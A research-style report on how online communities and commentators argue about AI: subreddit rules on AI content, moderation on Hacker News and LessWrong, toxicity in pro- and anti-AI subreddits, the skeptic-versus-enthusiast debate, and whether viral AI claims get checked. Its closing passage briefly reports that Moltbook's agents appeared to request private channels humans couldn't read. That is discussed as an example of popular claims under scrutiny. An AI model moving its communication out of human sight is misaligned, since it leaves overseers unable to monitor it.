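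*AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2024) provides the largest count of rules about AI. The researchers collected the rules of English-language subreddits in July 2023 and November 2024, and used a language model to find those that restricted AI tools or their output. The model's labels closely matched the researchers' own on test samples.

| Subreddits present at both dates | With AI rules, July 2023 | With AI rules, November 2024 |
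|---|---|---|
| All 227,737 | 1,348 (0.6%) | 2,808 (1.2%) |
| Largest 1% (2,278) | 192 (8.4%) | 390 (17.1%) |

The second row matters more to most Reddit users, because the largest subreddits have far more readers. In a bigger sample from 2024, Lloyd and colleagues found 4,458 AI rules. About 55% banned AI-generated content outright, 24% banned it with exceptions and 18% required people to disclose AI use. Almost half concerned images, and subreddits about art and celebrities were especially likely to have such rules. Only 0.5% of the subreddits with AI rules were about politics. Moderators most often cited quality and authenticity as their reasons.

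These rules govern posts made with AI, so a subreddit can ban AI images and still allow any opinion about AI. Lloyd and colleagues didn't count rules against hype or predictions of doom. A ban also doesn't guarantee that AI images disappear. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024) compared art subreddits that banned AI images with others whose rules didn't mention them. In the subreddits with bans, 0.21% of image posts were accompanied by text identifying the image as AI-made, compared with 0.12% in the rest. The bans may still have worked, since moderators have more reason to adopt one where AI images are already a problem. The count also leaves out anyone who hides their use of AI.

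Some moderators restrict discussion of AI itself. In April 2026 the moderators of r/programming, the largest programming subreddit, banned all content about large language models for a trial of two to four weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *The largest programming community on Reddit just banned all content*. Such a ban removes posts by both enthusiasts and skeptics. *AI and Programming Language Communities*, written by a moderator, describes the kind of pressure that leads to these rules. AI has made it much easier to produce posts that take up a programming subreddit's attention, without making those posts more useful to readers.

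Communities that favor AI have rules of their own. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) found that r/aiArt forbids users to question whether an image was made with AI, and that r/aianimeart accepts only AI-generated submissions. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reported that in 2025 the moderators of r/accelerate, a pro-AI subreddit, announced they had banned over 100 users who believed they had made an incredible discovery or had created or become a god. One moderator blamed chatbots for feeding these users' egos.

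An open ban on one side of the argument is easiest to find in a very small group. Notifier's *Subreddits Similar To* lists a community of 125 members with the rule "No decels or neutrals allowed", where "decels" are people who want to slow AI down. The same directory lists about 3.8 million members for r/singularity, a general forum about advanced AI and the future, so the small group's rule is weak evidence of what most Reddit users encounter.

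Moderators may want stricter rules than their readers. In *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 217 people about AI and question-and-answer sites, and suspect that the most active participants favor strict regulation and labeling, while less active ones would rather let AI and human answers compete. The researchers recruited volunteers through forums, a survey exchange and flyers, so the pattern may not hold for Reddit as a whole.

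TNW (2026) reported in August that Reddit planned to replace the enforcement tools in Automod, its automatic filter, with an AI system called Rules Hub. Moderators would write rules in plain language and the AI would interpret them. Reddit promised to test Rules Hub with moderators first, but ZURB reported that moderators complained it enforced only two of eight rules. If Rules Hub does replace Automod's tools, enforcement of a subreddit's rule against "AI hype" would depend partly on which claims about AI an AI system classifies as exaggerated.

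### Comments written by AI

Hacker News forbids both AI-generated and AI-edited comments. In 2025 the moderator dang said that generated comments had never been allowed, but he was reluctant to add a written rule, partly because he thought the community was handling the problem well. The site added one the next year, and it took effect on March 11, according to AIToolly's *Hacker News Updates Guidelines* (2026). The announcement was popular, and usefulposter's thread, *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans*, had 4,102 points and 1,582 comments about a day later.

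The rule covers only what people write on the site. In July 2026 dang said there was no similar rule yet for the articles they link to, though many readers discount text that sounds like AI. Moderators can't identify AI text with certainty. When dang looked into doubtful cases, most of the users had used something like a grammar checker and didn't think of it as AI editing. They lost comments because of how the comments sounded, regardless of what they said about AI.

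LessWrong allows AI output below its usual quality standard when the output is itself the subject of discussion. The poster must label it as a quotation, say which model produced it and how, and add something substantive. This lets people show what a model did, which is often the best evidence in an argument about its capabilities.

### Weighted votes and new members on LessWrong

LessWrong screens newcomers and gives extra weight to the votes of members with high karma. The argument for both rules is that they protect quality. Members who have written well for years have shown some judgment, a crowd of new accounts can't easily take over the rankings, and an early check stops spam before it spreads. Pressure for similar rules is building on Hacker News, where a thread asking the site to restrict posts from new accounts had more than 600 upvotes in March 2026. Key Discussions' *Hacker News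 moves toward restricting Show HN posts* (2026) reported that the top moderator was considering limits on Show HN, where users present their own projects.

The argument against weighted votes is that karma comes from other members' votes, so it partly measures how well someone's views fit the forum. If five established members whose votes each count for five downvote a comment, and 15 newcomers whose votes each count for one upvote it, the comment loses by 25 to 15. On a forum whose members have long worried about existential risk, weighted votes could lower the scores of newcomers who doubt it. Screening could have a similar effect, because a moderator who has seen the same objection many times may think it is uninformed, even if the usual answer to it is weak.

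The design doesn't prove that this happens. Established members may reward good criticism, and a forum can value skill in argument more than agreement. Forums may also manage without weighted votes. In *What I've Learned from Hacker News*, Graham recalled that he had once expected to need them to keep bad stories off the front page of the site he founded, but hadn't needed them so far. In dang's July 2026 thread, a user suggested separate arrows for agreement and helpfulness, with only helpfulness affecting the order. Readers could then disagree with an argument about AI without pushing it down the page, provided they used the two arrows honestly.

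### Abuse, range of opinion and breakaway forums

The best evidence concerns abuse. Lambert and colleagues cite research showing that moderators' tools can discourage hate speech and other rule-breaking. Pang and colleagues cite a study in which explaining removals reduced later ones. Lambert and colleagues cite other research in which onlookers broke the rules as often as before, so the benefit seems limited to people who receive an explanation. Altman credited flagging and moderation for a 30% rise in Hacker News' traffic over six months in 2014, but many other things could have caused it. Moderation can also make people more polite without changing their positions. Graham saw people post the same response angrily on Reddit and more calmly on Hacker News.

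Evidence that moderation narrows the range of opinion is much thinner. Some rules narrow it by definition, such as the one against "decels", and DeVault found stories on disputed subjects that users had flagged off Hacker News, including one about human influence on a hurricane. Hacker News's software briefly killed heavily downvoted comments, but Altman reversed the change after users argued that it punished unpopular opinions too harshly. None of this shows whether moderation leaves readers with a narrower range of beliefs about AI. To find out, researchers would have to compare the opinions in removed posts with those in the posts that stayed up, and allow for the possibility that abusive posts may be more common on one side.

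The idea that moderation drives dissenters to start their own forums is mostly conjecture. One reader commented under Shirriff's article that Hacker News had become so censored that he was moving to Lobsters, where moderation is more transparent, but Lobsters already existed. The group that excludes "decels and neutrals" may have been founded by people whose posts other moderators had removed, or by people who were tired of arguing. The founders' earlier posts and any record of their bans could help show which.

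## Why do AI enthusiasts and skeptics form opposing camps?

The forum that bans "decels" is tiny, but Reddit has much larger communities that exist to take sides on AI. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 21 "polarized AI communities", which they define as subreddits whose purpose is to support, oppose or argue about AI. For comparison, they added four big subreddits that discuss AI in general: r/ChatGPT, r/OpenAI, r/singularity and r/ArtificialInteligence (sic). They collected 931,640 posts in all, dating from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026.

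### Whom the two sides attack

Zhang and colleagues analyzed 335,647 posts, excluding deleted posts and those with almost no text. They used a language model to classify whether each post was toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to make people likely to leave a discussion, and to identify whom or what the author was attacking. To check the results, three researchers labeled 766 posts by hand. They agreed with 73% of the model's toxic labels in that sample, and the model caught 79% of the posts they considered toxic.

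| Type of community | Posts analyzed | Toxic posts | Main target of toxic posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI (4 subreddits) | 14,433 | 35.6% | People who oppose AI (67.2%) |
| Anti-AI (15) | 41,447 | 29.1% | People who support AI (46.5%) |
| Mixed (2) | 8,896 | 24.7% | Both sides, about equally |
| All polarized (21) | 64,776 | 30.0% | Mostly people |
| General (4) | 270,869 | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

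A post in a polarized community was almost seven times as likely to be toxic as one in a general community. Rates varied so much between subreddits that the differences among pro-AI, anti-AI and mixed communities could easily be due to chance, so they don't show that enthusiasts are ruder than opponents. Users of the three largest anti-AI subreddits mostly attacked people who support AI, but in r/clankers, an anti-AI subreddit named after an insult for AI systems, 84.1% of toxic posts attacked the systems.

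Much of this fighting seems to be about art. One subreddit, r/DefendingAIArt, supplied 94% of the pro-AI posts, and three others (r/antiai, r/ArtistHate and r/Ai_art_is_not_art) supplied 77% of the anti-AI posts. One pro-AI user called opponents fools who don't realize how much control people have over the AI images they make. People can argue about this even when they agree about what image generators can do.

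Zhang and colleagues classed r/AIDangers as anti-AI, although many of the threats its members discuss depend on AI being very powerful. Someone who posts in r/aislop may just be tired of AI-generated pictures. The label "anti-AI" therefore covers both fear of AI and dislike of it. Including r/AIDangers hardly changes the totals, because it supplied under 4% of the anti-AI posts, but the figures can't be used to tell how capability skeptics or risk skeptics behave.

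The study also left out comments and images, where a lot of the arguing happens. Removing posts without enough text cut the r/FuckAI sample from 5,444 posts to 516. The researchers also dropped posts that moderators had removed, so a subreddit with strict moderators will look more civil than its users are. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't match the two groups of communities for moderation, size or topic. The gap is too large to dismiss, but moderation may explain some of it.

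The conflict has grown mainly in the number of posts. The polarized communities had 124 usable posts in January 2023 and 4,712 in January 2026. The share of posts that were toxic rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024, then stayed fairly steady. After OpenAI released a new image generator in March 2025, a controversy followed over pictures in the style of the animation studio Ghibli. Posts in the polarized communities rose by 141%, but the toxic share barely changed.

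### Casey Newton's two camps

Journalists and academics have had a similar fight, though theirs is more about whether AI works. In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton argued in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* that AI's critics fall into two camps. One thinks AI is "fake and sucks" and will fade like earlier Silicon Valley fads, while the other thinks it is "real and dangerous". Newton associated the first view with people who criticize AI on social media and in newsletters, and the second, which he shared, with people who build or study it.

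To show that AI was real, Newton cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users at the time, the $250 billion technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure the next year, and uses such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice. This is good evidence that the technology is useful and that rich companies believe in it. His evidence of danger was weaker. Amazon's chief security officer had reported that hostile attempts on its systems rose from about 100 million to 750 million a day within six or seven months, but that figure doesn't separate attacks that used AI from the rest.

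Newton's main example of the first camp was Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, who had predicted that AI would "soon flame out". Newton conceded that Marcus doesn't exactly call AI fake, and he agreed with Marcus that AI needs its own regulator. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus called the division a false dichotomy and pointed out that skeptics often document AI's risks.

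The fullest reply was Benjamin Riley's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024), which described about nine kinds of skeptic. Some are cognitive scientists who think language models reason poorly but expect AI to improve by other means. Some are teachers who worry that students will let AI do the thinking that school is meant to make them do, a worry that assumes the technology works. Another group likes AI but thinks that talk of doom is overblown. Riley put Marcus in a category of his own. Only the group Riley called the "neo-Luddite wing" came close to Newton's description, and when Riley pressed Newton to name skeptics other than Marcus, Newton named only people from that wing.

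Riley used the label "technical AI skeptic" for people who want to understand what the tools can do and enjoy finding their faults. Willison (2024), a programmer, accepted the label for himself. Riley's account is convincing about the people he lists, but they are mostly professors, writers and others with a public reputation, so it can't show how many anonymous Reddit users think AI is fake and sucks.

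Newton treated beliefs about AI's capabilities (whether it is "fake") and beliefs about its dangers as a single question. Someone can think AI is both overrated and dangerous, as Marcus roughly does. Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, argued that AI is real but the hype is manufactured, which doesn't fit either camp. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* was harsher and accused Newton of echoing industry talking points.

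A better map comes from the computer scientist Morris (2026), in *VET*, who sorts public talk about AI by whether people think it is good or bad, how well they think it works, and how fast they expect it to improve and spread. She finds four common positions:

- Hype: AI is good, works very well and is improving fast.
- Doom: AI is just as powerful and fast-moving, but it could be catastrophic.
- Denial: AI is bad, works poorly and will improve slowly.
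- Normalcy: AI is moderately capable and will take decades to change society, as electricity did.

People in the first two groups agree about nearly everything except the outcome. People who hold the Denial view call AI ineffective and yet fear that it will spread too quickly. Morris thinks these beliefs appear to contradict each other, but they are consistent if buyers overestimate what AI can do, since an employer can replace good workers with a bad program.

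### The arguments about what AI can do

The skeptics' best-known slogan, that language models are "stochastic parrots", comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues. These models learn statistical patterns in text and use them to produce text. They would sound fluent whether or not they understood anything, so fluency is poor evidence of understanding. Anthis and colleagues found that the phrase appealed to interviewees who were tired of unrealistic expectations.

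People often stretch that sound warning about fluency into a claim about ability. How a program produces an answer doesn't determine whether the answer is right. Morris adds that most researchers and companies don't claim AI is intelligent in the way a person is, so arguments about the word "intelligence" often don't address their actual claims. She also objects to judging AI against perfection. A diagnostic program that makes mistakes could still help patients if it makes fewer than their doctors do.

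Marcus makes a more careful version of the argument. He spent years publishing simple problems that OpenAI's models got wrong, such as arithmetic for GPT-2 and everyday reasoning for GPT-3. GPT-4 later answered his examples correctly, as Newton pointed out. Marcus replied that newer models may have learned those exact examples from their training data, and that they still get slight variations wrong. His objection is reasonable, because a model can solve a published problem without mastering the skill behind it. Newton, however, quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's description of a cycle in which critics find a task that supposedly requires real intelligence, a bigger model does it, and the critics move on to a harder task. Testing models on new problems of the same type can settle such a dispute if both sides agree beforehand on what counts as success.

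Newton broke the prediction that progress will stall into roughly these steps: language models only predict, making them bigger has begun to bring smaller gains, these limits are permanent, and the companies will therefore never earn back what they have spent. The weakest step is the claim that the limits are permanent, because a company that reaches the limit of one method can try another. Marcus himself told Newton that AI will definitely improve, though perhaps not through generative AI. He also remarked that babies double in size every month or two "until they don't", which is a fair point about exponential growth but doesn't show when AI progress will stall. It hasn't stalled so far, and by June 2026 Morris could cite new solutions to long-standing mathematical problems.

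Enthusiasts often say that skeptics haven't really used the tools or don't want them to work. In an essay that Willison (2025) recommended, the programmer Thomas Ptacek argued that some of his smartest friends believed AI was a fad and, out of spite, were doing work by hand that language models already did better. Hacker News users posted 695 comments on the essay within two hours. Ptacek later said he had mainly wanted to break up a stale argument among people who didn't know how the tools worked.

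A skeptic who last tried a free chatbot two years ago should try a current one before judging AI, but inexperience doesn't explain all skepticism. Willison uses language models heavily and still accepted the label of skeptic, and Riley lists linguists and neuroscientists who use the models in research but doubt that the models understand language. The charge that skeptics refuse AI "out of spite" is about their motives, and they can still be right about its faults even if the charge is true. Skeptics could just as easily accuse enthusiasts of wishful thinking, since many enthusiasts have money or careers that depend on AI.

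### Is talk of danger a form of marketing?

Many skeptics say that AI companies warn of catastrophe to sell their products, since a program that could end the world must be impressive. Anthis and colleagues describe this "marketing ploy" explanation as a familiar idea that people can use to dismiss both hype and fearmongering. They think it may work especially well after scandals such as Theranos, the blood-testing company that exaggerated what its technology could do. But as a reason to disbelieve the warnings, it depends on several premises, some much stronger than others.

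In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. So did many people who don't run AI companies, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Morris notes that some signatories may only have meant that the risk wasn't zero, while headlines suggested that experts thought extinction could be near.

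It is less clear that the warnings bring in money. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tested the related argument that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does today. One premise is that such talk increases hype and investment. Funding for generative AI had grown almost eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that warnings caused this. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it attracted investors and alarmed people at the same time. They point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the risks of their products, and that frightening the public is a risky strategy for a company that wants to avoid regulation.

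According to *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), AI companies fuel much of the public panic about AI and benefit from it, because it draws attention away from present harms, makes a jumble of different technologies look like one powerful thing, and strengthens the companies' influence over their own regulation. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the panic distracts from present harms. They note that California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risk. This is only one example, and they concede that a focus on extinction could cause some distraction.

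Even if AI companies profit from warning about AI's dangers, that may not be why they do it. Whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks. That would be odd for a company that wanted everyone talking about danger, although it may have wanted to choose which dangers the public heard about. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said he left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company.

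Finally, a selfish motive wouldn't make the warnings false. Burglary is a real risk even though alarm salesmen profit from fear of it. The marketing argument is a good reason not to take a company's word for how powerful or dangerous its product is, but it isn't a reason to believe that AI is safe. It also hardly applies to people who warn about AI without selling it.

One of Swoboda's coauthors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development. A skeptic might discount the paper for that reason, as they discount the companies' warnings. But the paper sets out each premise separately, so readers can check the reasoning without trusting the people who wrote it. Its weakness is that it finds no evidence of an effect on investment but doesn't show that there was none. Nobody seems to have tested how investors react to warnings of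 extinction.

### Does dislike make people deny what AI can do?

A member of LessWrong has proposed that the public could come to deny AI's abilities much as some people deny climate change. Many people dislike AI, and people tend to think that something they dislike is bad in every way, so they conclude that AI doesn't work. Businesses could make this worse. If customers hate talking to AI, companies will avoid using it where people can see it, and the AI that people do encounter will be the cheapest available. Companies that exaggerate what their products can do also add to the problem. The writer's main worry is that people in denial would dismiss warnings about existential risk.

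The evidence for this is thin, as the writer admits. The main example is that Reddit users have dismissed real footage of humanoid robots as AI-generated. But some robot footage really is fake, and a person who thinks AI can produce a convincing video of a robot is not clearly denying its abilities. The writer found no polls on the question and could just as easily have found threads of people afraid of losing their jobs. To test the idea, researchers would have to ask the same people several times how much they like AI and what they think it can do, and see which answer changes first.

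Another LessWrong member suggested that people without technical training never knew how badly computers used to handle ordinary language. They already expected a computer to understand a question, so ChatGPT seemed like a slightly better search engine. This would explain why some people think AI is not very capable even though they don't dislike it. A different member said that some enthusiasts are in denial too, because they accept that AI will empower people but rule out that it could act against them.

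The original post used flat-Earth believers to show how stubborn people can be. One commenter replied that the comparison is more useful for understanding how outsiders see LessWrong, as a small group that holds an extreme belief and spends most of its time producing evidence for it. The commenter argued that most people don't examine that evidence, but notice that few others share the worry and find the whole thing odd. The commenter added that the public already expects AI to do harm, such as eliminating jobs, and that campaigners would do better to start from those concerns.

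This doesn't show that LessWrong is wrong about AI, since small groups with strange beliefs are sometimes right. But it does show that explaining away the other side's beliefs achieves little. It is easy to say of almost anyone that "they deny it because they dislike it" or "they fear it because their friends do", but neither explanation is evidence about what AI can do.

### Hype as a form of power

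So far both sides have treated hype as a problem of accuracy, and this report also defines it that way, as claims that go beyond the evidence available when people make them. In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026) argue instead that hype is a problem because it helps the AI industry concentrate money and power, spreads AI rapidly through the economy and leaves the public with little say over where the technology goes. On this view, a claim that AI will transform society can do damage even if it is true, because people who think the change is inevitable may stop asking whether they want it.

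An interviewee in Tech Policy Press' *how to study the phenomenon of tech hype* observed that some people are better able to create hype than others because they have more legitimacy and better access to platforms. For example, a Reddit user with an overexcited post about ChatGPT has far less influence than the head of OpenAI. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) examined company websites, blog posts and interviews by prominent technology figures, and *New York Times* articles, and concluded that privileged promoters and a media frenzy had together driven the hype about chatbots.

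Chowdhary and colleagues would therefore organize against hype, whereas Morris wants to teach people to judge claims better. Chowdhary and colleagues' view helps explain why some arguments about AI never end. An enthusiast posts a new test result, and a skeptic, who may not doubt the result at all, replies that billionaires shouldn't control the future. But if true claims can count as hype, as their definition allows, readers can no longer tell whether to believe a claim when someone calls it hype, and people who want a say over AI still need to know what it can do.

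### Identity, work, experience and separate forums

Four explanations for the split come up repeatedly: AI has become a matter of identity, it threatens people's work, the two sides have different experience with the tools, and they talk in separate forums. The identity and work explanations fit the Reddit evidence best, though nobody has tested the four against one another.

Experts who argue about AI mostly disagree about the future. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyze guests' arguments on the Lex Fridman podcast. When optimists and pessimists disagreed about existential risk, 40.1% of their basic differences concerned cause and effect, 25.7% concerned forecasts and only 11.1% concerned values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable but differ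 over whether powerful AI will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Podcast guests are hardly typical, and people don't always reveal their real reasons. Still, people can disagree about forecasts without insulting each other, so something else must explain the insults in polarized subreddits.

Identity is a plausible reason for the split. In *the ai backlash backlash*, Read writes that for many people AI came to stand for a technology industry with too much power, and that people who admitted using it, especially in creative fields, were intensely criticized. Using AI then becomes a sign of which side someone is on, and some moderators treat it that way. Zhang and colleagues found that in 2023 the moderators of an anti-AI subreddit were banning pro-AI users by hand because the bots that normally did it were down. In 2026 a user of a pro-AI subreddit asked why it didn't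 have a bot to ban members of anti-AI subreddits. Bans like these punish people for the group they belong to, regardless of what they wrote. This evidence is biased, however, because Zhang and colleagues chose these subreddits for being devoted to the conflict.

Fear of losing work would explain why so much of the hostility is about art. Artists worry that image generators copy their style without consent and take their jobs, and people who fear for their income have good reason to resent someone who celebrates the technology. That fear doesn't explain why anyone would think AI is weak, because a useless program is a much smaller threat to a career. Programmers face a similar threat, and Ptacek replied that they have always automated other people's jobs. That is a fair charge of hypocrisy, but it won't reassure programmers who are worried about their income. To test this explanation properly,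 researchers would need to know what the people posting do for a living, and they can't learn that from Reddit.

Different experiences with AI tools explain the quarrel among programmers better than they explain the anger in art subreddits. Given the gap Karpathy described between ChatGPT's voice mode and OpenAI's best coding model, two people can give opposite accounts of "AI" and both be telling the truth. But many people who post in art subreddits are angry about AI images they have seen, and better images would probably make them angrier.

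Separate forums probably do more to prolong the quarrel than to start it. The first post in r/antiai, now the largest anti-AI subreddit in the study, dates from March 2025, but about 30% of posts in the polarized communities were already toxic in 2024. Mixing the two sides doesn't seem to help much, since about a quarter of posts in the mixed communities were toxic. It is unclear whether joining a one-sided forum makes people more hostile or whether hostile people are more likely to join. Researchers could learn more by tracking accounts before and after they join and checking whether their posts elsewhere on Reddit also change.

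## Are popular claims about AI checked, and have they held up?

Arguments between AI enthusiasts and skeptics would mislead fewer people if someone in each thread asked for evidence early. In *When Visibility Outpaces Verification*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) measured how often this happens in two subreddits about AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. They describe a "Popularity Paradox", in which highly visible discussions get their first check late or never, but their counts support only part of that description.

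### How often people asked for evidence

One of the subreddits, r/moltbook, discusses Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people are only supposed to watch. The other, r/openclaw, is for people who use OpenClaw, the software behind many of those agents. Users of r/moltbook mostly speculate and share impressions, while users of r/openclaw mostly help each other install and fix things. Shi and DiFranzo collected 865 threads from January 1 to February 6, 2026, with a total of 1,868 comments, or about two per thread.

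The researchers then searched for verification cues, which are comments that ask for or supply a source, link or check of a claim. A comment counted if it contained a word such as "source", "evidence", "proof" or "link", a phrase such as "I checked" or "according to", or any web address. They took the time of the first such comment as the time of the thread's first check. They classed a thread as popular if its score was in the top quarter for its subreddit.

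| | Threads with a cue | Median time to first cue, where there was one |
|---|---|---|
| r/moltbook, popular | 37 of 112 (33.0%) | 4.21 hours |
| r/moltbook, other | 54 of 336 (16.1%) | 0.34 hours |
| r/openclaw, popular | 64 of 118 (54.2%) | 0.00 hours |
| r/openclaw, other | 105 of 299 (35.1%) | 0.00 hours |

In their abstract, Shi and DiFranzo write that popular threads had "significantly delayed or entirely absent" cues compared with other threads. Their table contradicts the claim about absence, since two-thirds of popular threads in r/moltbook had no cue, compared with five-sixths of other threads there.

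The difference in delay looks more impressive. In r/moltbook, the first check came after about four hours in popular threads and about 20 minutes in the others. When the researchers randomly shuffled the "popular" and "other" labels 5,000 times, they almost never got a gap that large, so the difference probably isn't due to chance.

### Counting the threads nobody checked

The medians cover only the threads where somebody asked for or offered evidence. They leave out 75 popular threads and 282 others in r/moltbook, which is most of the sample. Shi and DiFranzo also report what share of the checked threads had such a cue within one, six and 24 hours, so the shares of all threads can be calculated. For example, 27% of the 37 popular threads with a cue had one within an hour, which is 10 threads, or 9% of all 112 popular threads.

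| r/moltbook threads with a cue | Popular (112) | Other (336) |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 hour | 10 (9%) | 39 (12%) |
| Within 6 hours | 21 (19%) | 47 (14%) |
| Within 24 hours | 30 (27%) | 50 (15%) |
| By the end of the data | 37 (33%) | 54 (16%) |

By this measure, popular threads were less likely than other threads to contain a cue only in the first hour, and that difference was small enough to be chance. By the sixth hour they were more likely to contain one, and after a day they were almost twice as likely.

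The medians suggest the opposite because of a selection effect. A thread that goes quiet within an hour can only get a check in that hour, while a thread that stays busy all day can get its first check in the tenth hour. Suppose 100 threads go quiet after an hour, and 10 of them get a check in that hour. Another 100 stay busy all day, and 10 of them get a check in the first hour and 20 more get their first check later. The median delay is under an hour for the short-lived threads and several hours for the busy ones, even though both groups had the same number of checks in the first hour and the busy group ended up with three times as many.

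Shi and DiFranzo chart all the threads together. But they measure an unchecked thread's waiting time up to the end of the data, so the waiting time depends partly on when someone posted the thread.

The threads also didn't need a high score to count as "popular." The cutoff was 5.25 in r/moltbook, which in practice means six, and three in r/openclaw. By comparison, the Hacker News post about companies "under AI psychosis" had 1,404 points. Claims that reach a much larger audience might be checked much sooner or much later, and a study of threads this small can't show which.

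The study also doesn't show that a high score makes people less careful, and Shi and DiFranzo don't claim that it does. They recorded the scores when they finished collecting the data, so people who commented in the first hour hadn't seen those final scores. Popular threads may have had more comments, and so more chances for someone to write "link", and the researchers didn't adjust for this. Threads from the last few days had little time to collect either votes or checks, which would also make votes and checks appear correlated.

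The word list raises further doubts. OpenClaw is open-source software, and by the rules as described, a comment that merely calls it "open source" counts as a check. The median of 0.00 hours in r/openclaw is also odd, because it means less than 18 seconds, and hardly anyone can read a post, look something up and reply that quickly. Many of these cues may be automatic messages that contain a link, or links that people added under their own posts. Shi and DiFranzo instead credit the subreddit's practical culture. They inspected up to 25 matches per subreddit by hand and warn that the list misses sarcasm and technical objections, so the counts could be too high or too low.

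### What a late correction can still do

Shi and DiFranzo worry about the hours before the first check because of what they call "Narrative Lock-in", in which an early claim sets the terms of the discussion and later evidence has to compete with a story people already find coherent. They cite *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) as showing that later corrections can work less well than earlier ones, but the experiment in that paper found something close to the opposite.

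Brashier and colleagues showed 2,683 people 18 true and 18 false headlines. Depending on their group, people saw a "true" or "false" tag just before, alongside or just after each headline, or no tag at all. A week later, everyone rated the headlines again without tags. Tags shown afterward had reduced mistakes by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for tags shown alongside. Tags shown beforehand made mistakes slightly more common in one of two experiments and slightly less common in the other. The researchers think people remember a tag more easily when it follows their own judgment, because it then works as feedback.

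In that experiment, "after" meant seconds later, so the results don't show what happens after four hours. Brashier and colleagues suggest that a longer wait might even help, as delayed feedback on a test sometimes helps students. They also warn that people who scroll without thinking may benefit less.

Shi and DiFranzo have proposed an experiment that would fit forums better. Participants would read realistic Reddit threads that make the same claim about an AI agent. Half the threads would appear popular, and a check of the claim would come early, late or never, with the early and late delays matching those in the Reddit data. Participants would rate the claim's credibility before and after the check, say whether they would use the system, and later describe the thread from memory. This would test whether popularity and timing change beliefs among people who read the whole thread, but not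 among those who leave before the check appears, who may be the bigger problem.

The best evidence about those people comes from Community Notes, the feature that lets volunteers on X write corrections to misleading posts. X displays a note only if raters with differing views find it helpful. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from 2023 with proposed notes. They compared each of the 6,757 posts that displayed a note with a weighted average of similar posts whose notes never appeared. A note cut later reposts by 46.1% but total reposts by only 11.6%, because so many people had shared the post before the note appeared.

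Faster notes were associated with much larger reductions in total reposts. The reduction was 24.9% for notes that appeared within 12 hours, 12.3% for those that took 12 to 23 hours, 4.3% for those that took 24 to 47 hours, and 0.1% for later ones. Slaughter and colleagues caution that this comparison isn't causal, since posts that attract a quick note may differ from the rest, though a note can't prevent reposts made before it appears.

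Most Community Notes on X arrive late or not at all. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), notes have historically appeared after roughly 80% of a post's engagement had already happened, and 91% of posts with a proposed note never display one. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites a finding that only 13.5% of helpful notes appear before a post reaches its half-life. For health claims, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) measured a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 before raters reached a verdict. In that sample, 87.9% of notes never got enough ratings for a verdict.

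Ordinary replies challenge misleading posts on X much sooner than Community Notes do. In *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used software to search 2.2 million replies to 1,841 misleading posts for those that disputed the post with reasons or evidence. The first such reply came after a median of six minutes, and the first note after 9.7 hours. The number of corrective replies didn't differ significantly between politics, finance, entertainment, and science and technology, so claims about AI may follow the same pattern.

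The six-minute figure may overstate how quickly users correct posts, however. The software also found a corrective reply within two hours under 79% of random posts that had no note and no request for one. Either people dispute ordinary posts constantly, or the software sometimes mislabels replies as corrections. By a stricter count, which includes only replies that linked to a fact-checking site, only half came before the first note.

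Popular posts on X attracted many more corrective replies than obscure ones, but corrections made up a slightly smaller share of their replies. Similarly, in the recomputed Reddit figures, popular claims were more likely to get a check. A reader may have to scroll past many other comments to find the check.

### The bots that seemed to be plotting

None of these studies shows whether the claims that became popular were true. Four famous claims about AI show where errors entered, but they can't be used to estimate an error rate because people remember them for having gone wrong. The first concerns Moltbook, which opened on January 28, 2026. Within days, the agents there appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, discussed their own consciousness and asked for private channels that humans couldn't read.

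On X, Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Andrej Karpathy called it "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently", Business Today (2026) reported. Some headlines went further, and *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a science website that said the network "threatens a 'total purge' of humanity".

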